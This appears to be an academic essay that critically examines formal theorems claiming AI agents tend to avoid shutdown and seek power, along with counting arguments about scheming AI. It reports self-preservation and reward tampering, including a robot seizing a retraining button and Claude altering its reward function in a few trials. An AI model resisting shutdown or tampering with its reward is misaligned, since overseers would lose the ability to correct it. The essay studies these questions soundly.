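| Choose with probabilities that rise steeply with utility | 2 | 4 | 0 |
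| Choose at random among endings worth at least 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Choose at random among all three endings | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Always choose death | 6 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that seeks the worst ending survives as often as one that seeks the best. The result is less clear for an agent that settles for anything worth at least 3, because death ties with survival whenever death is worth 10 or 5. According to the caption of Turner and Tadepalli's table, two-thirds of the assignments strictly favour survival for this agent too, but the entries show that only two of the six do. This doesn't affect the theorem, which leaves ties out.

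### Why does random choice count?

The random chooser survives with probability two-thirds whatever the utilities are. It counts as retargetable, though the word seems wrong for an agent we can't steer, because the definition restricts only cases where death is more likely than survival, and for this chooser it never is. A chooser that always picked the cherry would qualify for the same reason. The "stubborn" chooser fails because no rearrangement of the utilities makes survival more likely than death. The definition therefore covers both agents that we can redirect towards survival and agents that were likely to survive anyway.

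This supports the possibility claim. An agent can end up with more options without wanting power or anything else. But it also makes the phrase "tend to seek power" much weaker than it sounds. A die lands on a number other than 1 five times in six without trying to avoid 1. If someone blocked the random chooser's path to the apple, it would have no reason to look for another route. People who worry about power-seeking AI usually have in mind an agent that would look for one, and Theorem 3.6 does not distinguish between these two kinds of agent.

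However, the random chooser does need some ability, because it has to bring about the outcome it picks at random. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to driving to a randomly chosen destination, which takes skill that turning the steering wheel at random does not. The theorem can apply to an agent with no goals, but whether it applies in a given environment may depend heavily on what the agent can do.

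### A learner with five actions

The paper's simplest example of learning is a *bandit* problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among actions whose rewards it doesn't know at first. The five actions here are the video game moves up, down, left, right and jump. Over 100 trials, the learner usually takes the action with the highest estimated reward, but with probability ε it explores instead. After the last trial it settles on the action with the highest estimate. In this example, A contains only "down", and B contains the other four moves.

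Each action's reward is fixed, so one try is enough to learn it. On any trial, the learner has at least an ε/4 chance of trying the best action. After T trials it has therefore found that action with probability at least

1 − (1 − ε/4)^T.

With ε = 0.2 and T = 100, this is 99.4 per cent, so the learner behaves almost like a perfect maximiser. If it has settled on "down", we can redirect it by swapping the reward for "down" with the reward for any of the other four moves. Theorem 3.6 then gives a ratio of at least four to one in favour of the other moves.

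The proof treats the chance of success as close to 1, which is reasonable only if the learner explores enough. With ε = 0.01, the formula guarantees only a 22 per cent chance. A learner that never explored, and that began with far too low an estimate of every move except "down", would keep going down however good the alternatives were, like the chooser that always picks death. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that a procedure which gradually approaches one with these tendencies will usually show them after a finite amount of training.

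The bandit result does concern learning, but it covers only single moves, and having more moves does not always mean having more options later. Suppose the player will die unless it goes down a ladder. If we permute the rewards for moves, most versions favour some other move, so the player dies. If we permute the rewards for later outcomes, most versions favour staying alive, and therefore going down. Because these results are opposite, we have to know which rewards a training procedure responds to before we can say what it will tend to produce.

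### Leaving the first room in Montezuma's Revenge

Turner and Tadepalli then consider long-term behaviour in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player avoids traps and collects treasure in a series of rooms. Rewards are rare, which makes the game hard for AI. They ask whether an agent will leave the first room.

The argument begins with a perfect maximiser that cares only about the screen it sees after 1,000 steps. Every possible screen has its own reward. Far more screens require leaving the room than staying in it, because there are more rooms, scores and collections of items to see. If there are n times as many, reward functions that favour leaving outnumber those that favour staying by at least n to one. The proof assumes that n is large without counting the screens, though the assumption is surely true of this game.

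The paper notes that reward functions with a separate number for every screen would look like random noise to a human. A more realistic reward function gives a fixed value to each key, sword, torch and amulet that the agent holds at the end. Only a key is available in the first room, and the swords, torches and amulets are outside it. With this kind of reward function, the guaranteed ratio for a perfect maximiser in the same game falls from n:1 to 3:1.

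This drop bears on the harmless network that Thorstad substitutes for the shutdown state. He calls it *Dreamland*, and an agent that enters it spends the rest of its time on something like counting sheep. If the network is large enough, the counting argument implies that most reward functions favour entering it. Defenders of the theorems could accept this, but developers could then make agents harmless by telling them about Dreamland. Defenders could instead reply that a sophisticated agent would value all the sheep-counting states much alike, which would keep them from inferring much from the number of states.

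The second reply seems right, but the item-based rewards show its drawback. Thousands of different screens contribute only four adjustable values, because the reward function treats most of them alike. Having many outcomes strengthens the tendency only if training can give those outcomes separate values. This condition applies to sheep-counting and equally to all the things an agent could do by avoiding shutdown.

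### Why DQN stays put

Unlike a perfect maximiser, which already knows how to reach every room, a real learning algorithm has to discover how. DQN, an early algorithm that combined reinforcement learning with deep neural networks, scored zero on this game in published experiments. Turner and Tadepalli infer that it never obtained the first key, which the player needs to leave the room.

If so, changing the values of the items makes no difference to DQN. If we raise the value of a sword from 5 to 500, DQN never picks up a sword, so it never receives the 500 and its training doesn't change. The same is true of the other items, so DQN stays in the first room under every item-based reward function, and no permutation can retarget it.

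Now suppose an algorithm can explore three more rooms, one of which contains a sword. When a key is worth 5 and the sword is worth 2, the algorithm trains an agent to take the key and stay in the first room. If we swap the values, the same algorithm trains an agent to leave and fetch the sword, because the algorithm can find the sword and learn what it is worth.

The argument is informal, and one detail needs correcting. The paper lists a key and a sword together among the collections this agent can finish with. Together they are worth 7 under both assignments, so an agent that could reliably get both would leave before the swap as well as after it. The swap changes the choice only for an agent that can get one item but not both. An algorithm that always trains agents to leave still satisfies the definition, but in the same trivial way as the random chooser.

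Turner and Tadepalli also assume that the items have different positive values. If every item were worth nothing, permuting the values would change nothing, and an algorithm whose agents stayed in the first room could not be retargeted. If every item carried a penalty, a learner that started in the first room could get the best possible return by touching nothing, and would probably stay there under every permutation. So even an algorithm that explores well is retargetable only relative to some set of rewards.

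They think that Go-Explore, an algorithm that remembers how to return to places it has already found, is even more retargetable. This is plausible, since Go-Explore can discover many more combinations of items. But this is a judgement about the algorithm's ability, and the paper does not prove that Go-Explore meets the definition.

### The training procedure and the trained policy

In these examples, retargetability is a property of the training procedure, while power-seeking is a property of the policy it produces. A developer supplies a reward function, and the training procedure, which may involve some randomness, produces a policy that determines how the agent behaves. To tell whether the procedure is retargetable, we compare the policies it produces from different reward functions.

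Even if we can adjust training to produce different policies, the finished policy may not be adjustable at all. If training has produced an agent that takes the key and stays in the first room, changing the value of a sword afterwards needn't affect what it does.

This limits what the theorem can contribute to the prediction claim. Even if we knew that a training procedure was retargetable, we would know only how its results vary across an orbit of reward functions, not what a particular trained system will do. We also could not establish retargetability by examining one system, because the property depends on what training would have produced with other rewards.

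Ending up in B also does not necessarily mean seeking power. Turner and Tadepalli say that a policy seeks power when its actions lead to states with high POWER, and that such states generally allow larger sets of outcomes. However, Theorem 3.6 applies to any two sets that meet its conditions, and the paper does not calculate POWER for the rooms in Montezuma's Revenge. Leaving the first room probably does increase the agent's options there, but in another environment someone would have to show that reaching B has this effect.

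### Does more capable mean more retargetable?

The contrast between DQN and Go-Explore leads Turner and Tadepalli to speculate that more impressive training procedures will generally be more retargetable. A useful procedure can teach many tasks, which suggests that we can redirect it toward many different outcomes. Turner (2022) also claims in his doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, that useful training processes are often retargetable.

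The clearest illustration gives a reward of 1 for the opening state of a game and 0 for every other state. Any reasonable algorithm will train an agent to stay in the opening state. If we move the reward to the end of the game, only an algorithm that explores very well will train an agent to reach it. A weak algorithm therefore trains agents that stay at the start in both cases, while a strong one trains agents that go where the reward is.

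Turner and Tadepalli extend this to the real world. In 2022 they thought that training an agent to complete a task was not yet dangerous, because agents could not learn the complicated actions needed to stop their designers from switching them off. They expect this to change as training improves. They also suggest that a capable agent may develop its own goals during training, and that different rewards would produce different goals, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would change her priorities. They call this last step speculation.

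The argument is convincing about one obstacle, because an algorithm that can't find the way out of a room can't train an agent to leave, and greater ability removes that problem. But retargetability also requires training to respond in the right way when we rearrange the rewards, and ability alone doesn't ensure that. If a developer always added a large penalty for leaving the first room, her agents would stay there even if the algorithm explored very well, because swapping the values of the key and the sword wouldn't change the penalty. Similarly, an agent that first learned by imitating cautious players and kept their habits through later training might know the way out but rarely use it.

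Greater capability can make a procedure more retargetable over some outcomes without making it retargetable over all of them. Whether training by gradient descent meets the retargetability condition for the outcomes that matter, such as shutdown, depends on how that training works.

### Where the result does not apply

Turner and Tadepalli describe three situations in which their results either don't apply or are not a cause for concern:

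- The AI is aligned with human interests. We might want a robot that makes maps to prevent itself from being switched off, for example. They add that nobody yet understands how to align highly intelligent agents.
- The AI's decision-making is not retargetable.
- The AI's decision-making is retargetable over something like individual actions, but not over final outcomes. They consider this less worrying but also less useful in practice.

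We would want the map-making robot to protect itself from a rockfall but not from an owner who had decided to switch it off, so an aligned robot would have to distinguish the two cases.

Turner and Tadepalli do not currently see how to apply Theorem 3.6 to partially observable environments with infinitely many states, although the theorem assumes neither full observability nor a finite environment.

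Their list also leaves out a possibility that the counting allows. Training could be retargetable over final outcomes and produce an imperfectly aligned agent, while the developer happened to use one of the minority of reward functions that favour the smaller set. Such an agent might misjudge many things and still let its owner switch it off.

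## How does training by gradient descent differ from what the theorems assume?

Turner and Tadepalli's theorem applies only if there is a parameter that we can permute and a procedure whose choices respond to it in the right way. In the Pac-Man example, the parameter is a list of three utilities. Developers make a system such as ChatGPT or Claude in several stages, and it is much less obvious what the parameter would be in those stages.

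### How developers make a current system

In *pretraining*, developers start with a neural network whose settings are random numbers and a very large collection of text. The network takes a passage and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the one that actually came next, so a probability of 0.2 gives a penalty of about 1.6 and a probability of 0.9 gives about 0.1. Gradient descent adjusts the settings to reduce the penalty. After enough repetitions, the network can continue almost any kind of text, including stories about robots that refuse to be switched off.

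In the reinforcement learning that follows, the system writes answers or carries out tasks, such as repairing a computer program, and receives a score. The score may come from an automatic test, or from a second network that predicts which answers people will prefer. In the simplest method, each action changes the settings by an amount proportional to

(reward − average reward) × (the direction that makes the action likelier).

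Suppose a system solves one programming problem in four, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. A success has a multiplier of 0.75, which makes the steps that led to it more likely, while a failure has a multiplier of −0.25, which makes its steps somewhat less likely. Developers often add a penalty that keeps the system's behaviour close to that of the pretrained network.

### What would we permute?

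Pretraining has no reward function to permute. Turner and Tadepalli say only that their theorem might somehow apply to networks trained by other methods. Reinforcement learning does have a reward function, but by that stage the network is no longer neutral between outcomes, because it produces some actions readily and others almost never.

Suppose a pretrained network would take a certain action once in ten million attempts, and reinforcement learning gives it a million attempts. The network has about a 90 per cent chance of never taking the action during training. If it never does, raising the reward for that action has no effect. The same was true of DQN and the sword in Montezuma's Revenge, although DQN lacked the skill to reach the sword, whereas here pretraining has made the action rare.

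The penalty for straying makes the starting point matter even for actions that the system does try. By a standard result, the best policy under such a penalty gives each outcome a probability proportional to

(starting probability) × exp(reward/β),

where a larger β means a stronger penalty. Suppose that β is 1 and that Pac-Man's starting network dies 99.8 per cent of the time and reaches each fruit 0.1 per cent of the time. If death is worth 5 and the cherry 10, the formula gives death a weight of about 148 and the cherry a weight of about 22, so Pac-Man still dies 87 per cent of the time. Survival becomes likelier than death only when death is worth 0. Four of the six assignments therefore favour death, which reverses the original count. If the network had started with an equally strong habit of surviving, all six would favour survival. Since this procedure responds to reward and can reach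 every outcome, neither of these faults explains the reversal.

We could instead treat a user's instruction as the parameter. A trained system may fetch a cherry for one user and an apple for another, depending on what each asks for, so instructions can redirect it without further training. A theorem about permuted instructions would describe what happens when we swap "cherry" with "death" in a request. But users do not send those two requests equally often, and a system may have learned to refuse one of them.

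The remaining candidate is a goal that the network itself has acquired. An argument that Turner made after his first paper shows why this goal might differ from the reward function.

### Does a system trained on reward pursue reward?

In 2022 Turner argued that reward "is not the optimization target" in reinforcement learning, and that it is a mistake to assume a clever enough agent would want reward for its own sake. Many people had inferred this from the way textbooks often describe reinforcement learning, as training an agent to maximise reward. Turner says he believed it himself throughout his doctorate.

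His example is a robot that learns to put rubbish in a bin because a person presses a button whenever it does. Each press strengthens the processing that led to the action, such as recognising rubbish and moving towards it. Suppose the robot later works out what the button does. It could press the button itself, but its training has never strengthened a tendency to act for the sake of button presses. Knowing that the button would change its behaviour doesn't give it a reason to want the change.

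Turner responds to the objection that training favours agents that get a lot of reward by arguing that it also favours everything that goes along with getting reward. If an agent is rewarded for reaching the exit of a maze, and the exit is the only red object there, training selects just as strongly for agents that head for red objects. Similarly, evolution selected our ancestors for reproductive success, yet most people spend their days pursuing other things.

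Turner's argument concerns methods like the one in the formula above, where reward multiplies each change to the settings. How widely it applies is disputed. According to the online discussion *When Is Reward Ever the Optimization Target?*, the pseudonymous writer gwern holds that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The clearest case is a system that chooses its moves by searching for the sequence with the highest predicted reward.

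Turner has also withdrawn part of the argument. He had assumed that an agent would develop other interests before it had any concept of reward, as children come to value their friends before they learn about the brain's reward system. But a pretrained network has already learned about reward, and about AI systems that crave it, from its training text, so reinforcement learning could strengthen that way of thinking from the start. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce it. He cites an Anthropic experiment in which Claude altered its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

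If Turner is right, the 2021 theorems don't directly describe trained agents, but such agents could still be dangerous. If the robot has come to care about tidiness, it might seek control of the button to stop anyone from training it to care about something else. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher whose conversations with Turner led to the argument, pointed this out and called it power-seeking rather than reward-seeking. Omohundro's and Bostrom's reasoning can therefore apply to whatever goals a system learns, so we need to know which goals training is likely to produce.

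### Goals that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to answer this. They assume that an agent acquires a goal in training, which they represent as a reward function that may differ from the developer's. They aim to show that avoiding shutdown is "probable" (likely to arise in trained agents) and "predictive" (useful for forecasting what an agent will do in new situations). These aims are close to the tendency claim and the prediction claim.

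"Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents" separates the states that the agent visited in training from those it did not. It defines the *training-compatible goal set* as the set of all reward functions under which the agent's behaviour in training was the best available. One example is CoinRun, a video game in which an agent is rewarded for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit the agent's behaviour. When researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

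In Krakovna and Kramar's *shutdown setting*, the agent arrives after training in a state it has never visited. One action is certain to lead to a terminal state, which is also new to the agent, and all the other actions lead elsewhere. No reward is negative. The agent receives the terminal state's reward only once, whereas in the 2021 environments it receives a terminal state's reward at every step.

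The alternative to shutting down is to reach a *recurrent* state, one that the agent can keep returning to with certainty. Let V be the discounted number of visits it can make to that state, counting from the next step. If γ is 0.9 and the agent can go straight to a room and stay there, V is 10, as in the eight-state environment.

Suppose an agent in an unfamiliar building can shut down or go to the kitchen, the library or the workshop and stay there. Its goal gives a reward of 20 to shutdown, 1.5 to the kitchen, 1 to the library and 0.5 to the workshop. The table shows the total reward from each choice, before and after we swap the rewards for shutdown and one room.

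| Goal | Shutdown | Kitchen | Library | Workshop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | **20** | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Shutdown and kitchen swapped | 1.5 | **200** | 10 | 5 |
| Shutdown and library swapped | 1 | 15 | **200** | 5 |
| Shutdown and workshop swapped | 0.5 | 15 | 10 | **200** |

The same thing happens with other numbers. Let S be shutdown's reward and R the reward of a recurrent state for which V is greater than 1. If shutting down is best, S must be at least V × R, and so, ties aside, greater than R. After the swap, the agent can get at least V × S by going to the recurrent state and only R by shutting down. Since

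V × S > S > R,

shutting down is no longer best.

Krakovna and Kramar argue that the swapped goals still belong to the training-compatible set, because the swaps affect only states the agent never visited in training. Swaps with different rooms also give different goals, because each puts the high reward in a different place. The conditions for multiple retargetability therefore hold, with n equal to the number of reachable recurrent states for which V is greater than 1. At least n/(n + 1) of the goals favour avoiding shutdown, not counting ties. The guaranteed share rises from a half with one such state to 99 per cent with 99.

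A more patient agent has more of these states. Suppose it can first reach a state after ten steps and can return every ten steps. V is about 0.6 when γ is 0.9, so the state doesn't count towards n, but V is about 9.6 when γ is 0.99, so it does. Krakovna and Kramar prove that V grows without limit as γ approaches 1, so eventually every reachable recurrent state counts.

The true share can be far above the minimum. If the four rewards in the building are 4, 3, 2 and 1, shutdown is never best, because the agent gets at most 4 from it and at least 30 from the best room. If we draw each reward at random between 0 and 1, shutdown is best only once in 4,000 draws. It would be best once in four draws if it gave its reward at every step, as the rooms do. Most of the difference therefore comes from how we represent shutdown, not from the number of rooms.

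### Which assumptions carry the result?

Krakovna and Kramar list six simplifying assumptions, and they ask for further work on relaxing them and on how likely they are to hold:

- The agent learns a goal during training.
- Training picks that goal at random from the training-compatible set.
- There are finitely many states and actions.
- No reward is negative.
- The discount rate is high.
- The agent can't get from the new state back to any state it visited in training.

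The result depends on the assumption about negative rewards. With rewards of 4, 3, 2 and 1, shutdown is never best. If we subtract 5 from each, shutdown is always best, because shutting down now gives a total reward of at least −4, while staying in even the best room gives at most −10. Subtracting the same amount from every reward can change the best policy only if the agent is able to stop. We can't tell from the training-compatible set where the zero point of a learned goal would be.

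The requirement that states recur matters more than the assumption that the environment is finite. For a system that works with text, we might take the state to be everything it has read and written so far. This text gets longer at each step, so no state recurs, n is zero, and the theorem guarantees nothing. To apply the theorem, we would have to define the state by things outside the conversation that can recur, such as the condition of a computer the system controls.

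Krakovna and Kramar note that in CoinRun the agent can't get from the new levels back to the old ones. Their proof also seems to need the reverse, that the agent can't get from the old levels to the new ones. Suppose that in training a robot always walked past a door with the kitchen behind it. If we raise the kitchen's reward from 1.5 to 20, walking past the door may no longer be the robot's best option, in which case the new goal doesn't fit its training. We can avoid this by comparing only the courses of action that the agent tried in training, or by assuming that it could not have reached the new states from the training states. That assumption holds for separate game levels, but not for a robot that can walk from its training area into the rest of the building.

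The theorem also assumes that shutdown is new to the agent. If developers switch a system off many times during training and reward it for allowing this, it has visited the shutdown state, and we can no longer freely swap that state's reward. Such training is therefore an obvious first step for a developer worried about the theorem, though the system might still treat an unfamiliar kind of shutdown differently.

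An argument that assumes a learned goal must also assume that the agent chooses the best action for that goal in places it has never been. Turner and Tadepalli had dropped the requirement of perfect choice, but Krakovna and Kramar bring it back. A trained agent may pursue its goal well enough for the result to hold approximately, and the CoinRun agent did run competently to the end of the new levels. But a confused agent might shut down by accident.

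The result depends more on the random choice of a goal than on any other assumption. Krakovna and Kramar assume a uniform draw, which is impossible if rewards are unbounded, but the proof needs only that each goal is as likely as the versions of it we get by swapping rewards. In the building, a goal that gives 20 to shutdown and 1.5 to the kitchen must be exactly as likely as one that gives 1.5 to shutdown and 20 to the kitchen. Without this assumption, n/(n + 1) is still a correct count of goals, but we can no longer use it as the probability that a trained agent will avoid shutdown.

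### Equal counts and unequal chances

In the Pac-Man table, a moderate bias in training is enough to outweigh the four-to-two count in favour of survival. Suppose training is five times as likely to produce each of the death-favouring assignments as each of the others. The two death-favouring assignments then have a combined weight of 10 and the other four a combined weight of 4, so the probability that Pac-Man prefers death is 10/14, or about 71 per cent.

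More generally, suppose there are n goals that favour avoiding shutdown for each goal that favours shutdown, and that training is w times as likely to produce a goal of the second kind. The probability that the agent prefers shutdown is then

w/(w + n).

The agent is more likely than not to prefer shutdown once w is greater than n. With 99 recurrent states, it would still probably prefer to avoid shutdown under a fairly strong bias towards it, but if w were 1,000 it would prefer shutdown 91 per cent of the time. The bias could also go the other way. If training made each death-favouring assignment in the Pac-Man table only a fifth as likely as each of the others, the probability of preferring death would fall from a third to one in eleven. The theorems give us only n, so we have to study training to find w.

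The value of w is probably often far from 1. People use neural networks because what a network learns from some cases carries over to others. If a goal were always as likely as its swapped versions, nothing the agent learned in training would affect how it ranks one unvisited state against another. But the CoinRun agent learned to run to the end of the level, and it did the same in new levels. Swapping the reward for one unseen finishing point with the reward for an unseen patch of wall gives a goal that also fits the training, but nobody would expect a network to learn it.

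### The dispute over counting arguments

A public dispute about this kind of reasoning began over the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's work on whether training might produce *schemers*, AI systems that behave well in training only because this serves some hidden aim. One of his arguments is that a great many aims could motivate scheming, whereas a system that does well without scheming needs a fairly specific aim. So other things being equal, we should expect gradient descent to find a schemer.

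Belrose and Pope (2024) reply in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn arithmetic. There are 100 million ways to pair two numbers of up to four digits, and 19,999 possible sums. In one experiment, researchers trained a network on only 992 of these problems. The number of ways to answer the remaining problems, right or wrong, has more than 430 million digits. All of them are consistent with a perfect score in training, but almost all get nearly every remaining problem wrong. If gradient descent picked among them at random, the network would have had no real chance of learning to add, yet such networks do learn to answer problems they haven't seen.

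Experiments cited by Belrose and Pope show that networks can represent bad solutions. By rewarding failure on a separate set of examples, researchers produced networks that were nearly perfect on their training data and no better than chance on new data. Ordinary training by gradient descent found a network that scored 98.5 per cent on new data, even though many of the bad networks had parameters close to its own.

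We could make an argument like Krakovna and Kramar's proof about a network that adds correctly. In their proof, an agent's goal still fits its training after we swap the rewards of unvisited states. Similarly, the network's training score stays the same if we shuffle its answers to problems that were not in its training. By counting the shuffled versions, we could prove that the overwhelming majority of solutions fail on new problems. The proof would be sound, but we would learn almost nothing from it about the network that training actually produces.

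Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the *principle of indifference*, under which we give every possibility equal probability when we have no reason to favour any. The principle works for dice because people make dice to be fair. They also reject the idea that a system has a separate slot for its goal, which training could fill with one goal as easily as another. In their view, a system's goal is a description of a pattern in its behaviour, and the behaviour is more basic than the goal. If so, there may be nothing inside a trained system that corresponds to the reward function in the theorems. They conclude that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1 per cent or less.

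That figure goes well beyond what the arithmetic example supports. The example shows that gradient descent strongly favours some solutions over others, but not that it favours the ones we want. The CoinRun agent also generalised, but to the wrong goal. A reader commenting on Belrose and Pope's essay pointed out that the problem went away when researchers moved the coin in just a couple of per cent of the training levels. This is encouraging because an astronomical number of strange goals still fitted the training, but the researchers had to know which two goals to tell apart.

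Some critics argued that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger agrees that it is a mistake to count *functions*, the possible ways of matching answers to questions, and would count the network's settings instead. Suppose a network has 100 possible settings, of which 90 make it add correctly and 10 make it give one particular set of wrong answers. Counting the two functions gives even odds that the network adds correctly, while counting settings gives odds of nine to one. Simple functions generally correspond to more settings, so counting settings predicts that networks will generalise.

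Turner, who sided with Belrose and Pope, accepts that there is some evidence for this approach, because the share of parameter settings that produce a function seems to be a fair guide to how often gradient descent finds it. He objects that nobody understands the parameter settings of a large network well enough to say what share of them would produce a schemer, and he reports that Hubinger agrees. The power-seeking theorems have the same gap, because they permute rewards and we don't know how many parameter settings of a real network correspond to each permuted goal.

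Carlsmith replied differently, with an analogy. Suppose all we know about Bob is that he went to a restaurant in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. It seems sensible to think he quite likely had Chinese food. If we later learn that he went golfing last week, although the city has many more cinemas than golf courses, this tells us little about what he eats. Similarly, Carlsmith thinks that networks' learning to add doesn't show that they avoid scheming. He accepts that direct evidence about Bob's tastes, or about what gradient descent tends to produce, would quickly outweigh the count.

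This is a reasonable defence of counting when we know nothing else, but it gives the theorems a modest role. We know a good deal about how developers train AI systems, and an estimate based on the count alone ignores it. Developers choose the tasks and the rewards, start from networks already trained on what people have written about obedience and survival, and test the results.

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, an online essay from May 2026, adds a problem that arises even if we know nothing. Suppose we draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the circle, and then draw a line across the circle at random. The chance that the line is longer than a side of the triangle is one-third if we choose the line's two ends at random, a half if we choose a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at a right angle, and a quarter if we choose the line's midpoint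 at random within the circle. Each method treats all its possibilities equally, so the question has no single answer until we specify how to draw the line.

The power-seeking theorems avoid this ambiguity within a given model because they specify exactly what they permute, but it returns when we choose the model. In Montezuma's Revenge, for example, the guaranteed ratio depended on whether we gave separate rewards to screens or to kinds of item. To choose between these counts, we need to know which features a trained network uses to evaluate outcomes.

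In the discussion below the 2026 essay, one reader objected that almost any way of counting would make friendly goals rare. The essay's writer replied that, of all the DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, perhaps only a tiny fraction would give it legs. Intelligent animals with legs are still common, because natural selection favours legs in many environments. The writer accepts counts as some evidence, but gives them less weight the further they are from how developers train AI systems. That standard seems fair, and Krakovna and Kramar's count meets it better than the 2021 one because it excludes goals that conflict with the agent's training, though it still treats the remaining goals as equally likely.

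### Turner's later view of his theorems

Turner now thinks much less of the theorems than he once did. Before the first paper appeared, another researcher told him online that it was misguided to think about optimal policies, because the optimal policy in anything like the real world would be impossibly complex. Turner replied that a physicist can start with a spherical cow and add details later. He has since added a note saying that the critic was right and that his work was much less useful because he didn't listen. He still finds the theorems interesting, but as results about goals that an agent represents internally and uses in planning, not about the best policy for a developer's reward function.

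When he presented the 2022 sequel, he wrote that the 2021 paper makes the mistake about reward very strongly and that the sequel makes it less strongly. He also wrote that the sequel had a chance of applying to realistic agents and training. He thought it was informative about decision-makers that care about outcomes, such as how many diamonds a decision leads to.

By March 2024 Alex Turner had become much harsher about both of his papers on power-seeking. In a memo supporting Belrose and Pope's argument, he called himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments" and cited the two papers as evidence. He also wrote that he had misdirected thousands of hours into proving power-seeking theorems because he believed that trained agents maximise reward.

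Turner's regret doesn't make the theorems less true, and "irrelevant" is too strong if a system has an internal goal of the kind he described. For such a system, the theorems correctly identify which goals would make it worthwhile to keep options open. His criticism succeeds against the further step of inferring, from the number of such goals, the chance that training produces one. Krakovna and Kramar's random draw was also meant to supply that step.

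The memo is also narrower than its tone suggests. Turner was arguing against the idea that pretraining followed by light reinforcement learning would by itself produce a schemer, and he explicitly set aside training meant to make a system act autonomously. He said he was worried about people turning AI systems into agents and instructing them to complete large projects. Developers now train systems to carry out long tasks on their own, so the case he set aside is now common. The objection to equal counting still applies in that case, but his reasons for expecting pretrained systems to have no far-reaching goals of their own are weaker for systems trained to pursue goals.

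## What may we conclude if the theorems describe a credible world?

The assumptions of the power-seeking theorems are false of most trained systems, but that alone doesn't make the theorems useless. Economists constantly reason from models with false assumptions. Sugden (2000), who builds such models himself, asks in *Credible Worlds* how this can be legitimate. He has no sympathy for colleagues who admit in private that they are only playing a game.

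Sugden argues that a model of this kind describes a world the economist has made up, rather than a simplified version of ours. The economist works out what happens in that world and then draws conclusions about ours by *induction*, which is reasoning from particular cases to more general claims. He argues that we can be more confident in this step the more easily we can see the made-up world as one that could have been real.

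### Schelling's checkerboard

One of his main examples is a model of racial segregation that the economist Thomas Schelling published in 1978. You scatter dimes and pennies over a board of 64 squares, leaving some squares empty. The coins stand for two groups of people. A coin is content if, say, at least a third of its neighbours are its own kind, so a dime with eight neighbours is content with up to five pennies among them. You move each discontented coin to the nearest empty square where it would be content, even if this makes other coins discontented, and continue until every coin is content.

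Separate blocks of dimes and pennies nearly always form, although no coin moves merely because it is in a minority. Sugden ran the model on a computer and got the same result. He adds that segregation develops however mild the preference is, but not if the coins have no preference about their neighbours. Within the model, then, the mild preference causes the segregation.

Strictly speaking, this is only a result about checkerboards. Sugden points out that if we list every assumption, we get a theorem, "if people lived on a grid, and came in two kinds, and so on, their cities would be segregated", and not a claim about any city. The checkerboard isn't a real place with the detail removed either, and to show this he asks what we would have to remove from Norwich to turn it into one.

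Sugden gets from the board to real cities by treating the model like ordinary evidence. Someone who found segregated housing in Baltimore, Philadelphia and Detroit would expect to find it in Cleveland, because the housing markets of these cities probably work in similar ways. He suggests treating Schelling's city as one more such city. This is reasonable only if its residents are like real people, and Schelling helps us see them that way by describing baseball players at a training camp who are happy to eat at a mixed table but feel self-conscious about joining six players of the other colour. Sugden compares such a model to a realistic novel, in which the events never happened but the characters behave as people like them would.

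The power-seeking theorems have a similar appeal, because in both models a pattern appears without the motive people thought it needed. Many people believed that sharp segregation required deliberate policy or strong prejudice, and LeCun and Zador believed that a machine would need something like a survival instinct to protect itself.

### Three patterns of inference

Sugden sets out three ways of reasoning from a model, using R for a regularity and F for the factors that cause it. In Schelling's case, R is segregation and F is a mild dislike of being heavily outnumbered.

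| Statement | Explanation | Prediction | Abduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the model world, F causes R | Premise | Premise | Premise |
| F operates in the real world | Premise | Premise | Conclusion |
| R occurs in the real world | Premise | Conclusion | Premise |
| In the real world, F causes R | Conclusion | | |

In each column, the premises could be true and the conclusion false. In *How fictional accounts can explain*, a reply to the philosopher Julian Reiss, Sugden (2012) says he should have written that the premises give us "some reason" to believe the conclusion.

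For the theorems, R is that agents avoid shutdown. F is harder to identify, because a theorem that counts reward functions describes no agents, and so no regularity in what agents do. We have to add the agents ourselves, so suppose we add six Pac-Men, one for each way of assigning 10, 5 and 0 to death, the cherry and the apple. Four of them survive, partly because each chooses the ending it values most, and partly because two of the three endings require staying alive. If we remove the apple and use two utilities, only one of two Pac-Men survives. The majority for survival among the six also depends on our having added exactly one Pac-Man for each assignment, since enough extra copies of the Pac-Men that prefer death would reverse it.

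F therefore has three parts: the agents choose based on outcomes, more outcomes lie on one side, and the agents' goals are spread evenly over the rearrangements. Because of the third part, the majority in the theorems depends on which agents we assume exist. Schelling's model differs in this respect, because its segregation follows from the preferences of residents we can recognise.

A model can explain a regularity only if someone has observed it, and in 2021 no one had observed one in advanced AI systems. Turner and colleagues explicitly made no claim about when large-scale power-seeking might become plausible. Their model therefore lacked one of the main sources of support that Sugden describes. It is hard to build a simple model that reproduces a known pattern while keeping to the usual rules of good modelling, so success is surprising, and the surprise gives us some reason to take the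 model seriously. A model built before anyone has found the pattern can't get this support. Later observations of systems resisting shutdown could supply the missing regularity, but we would still have to show that F was at work in those systems.

Abduction seems to avoid that requirement, because it treats the presence of F as the conclusion. How much we can infer depends on how likely the behaviour would be without F. Suppose we think there is an even chance that F is present in a system, and that the system would resist shutdown 80 per cent of the time with F and 10 per cent of the time without it. Seeing the system resist then raises the chance that F is present to 89 per cent. But if training on stories about defiant robots would make it resist 60 per cent of the time even without F, the chance rises only to 57 per cent.

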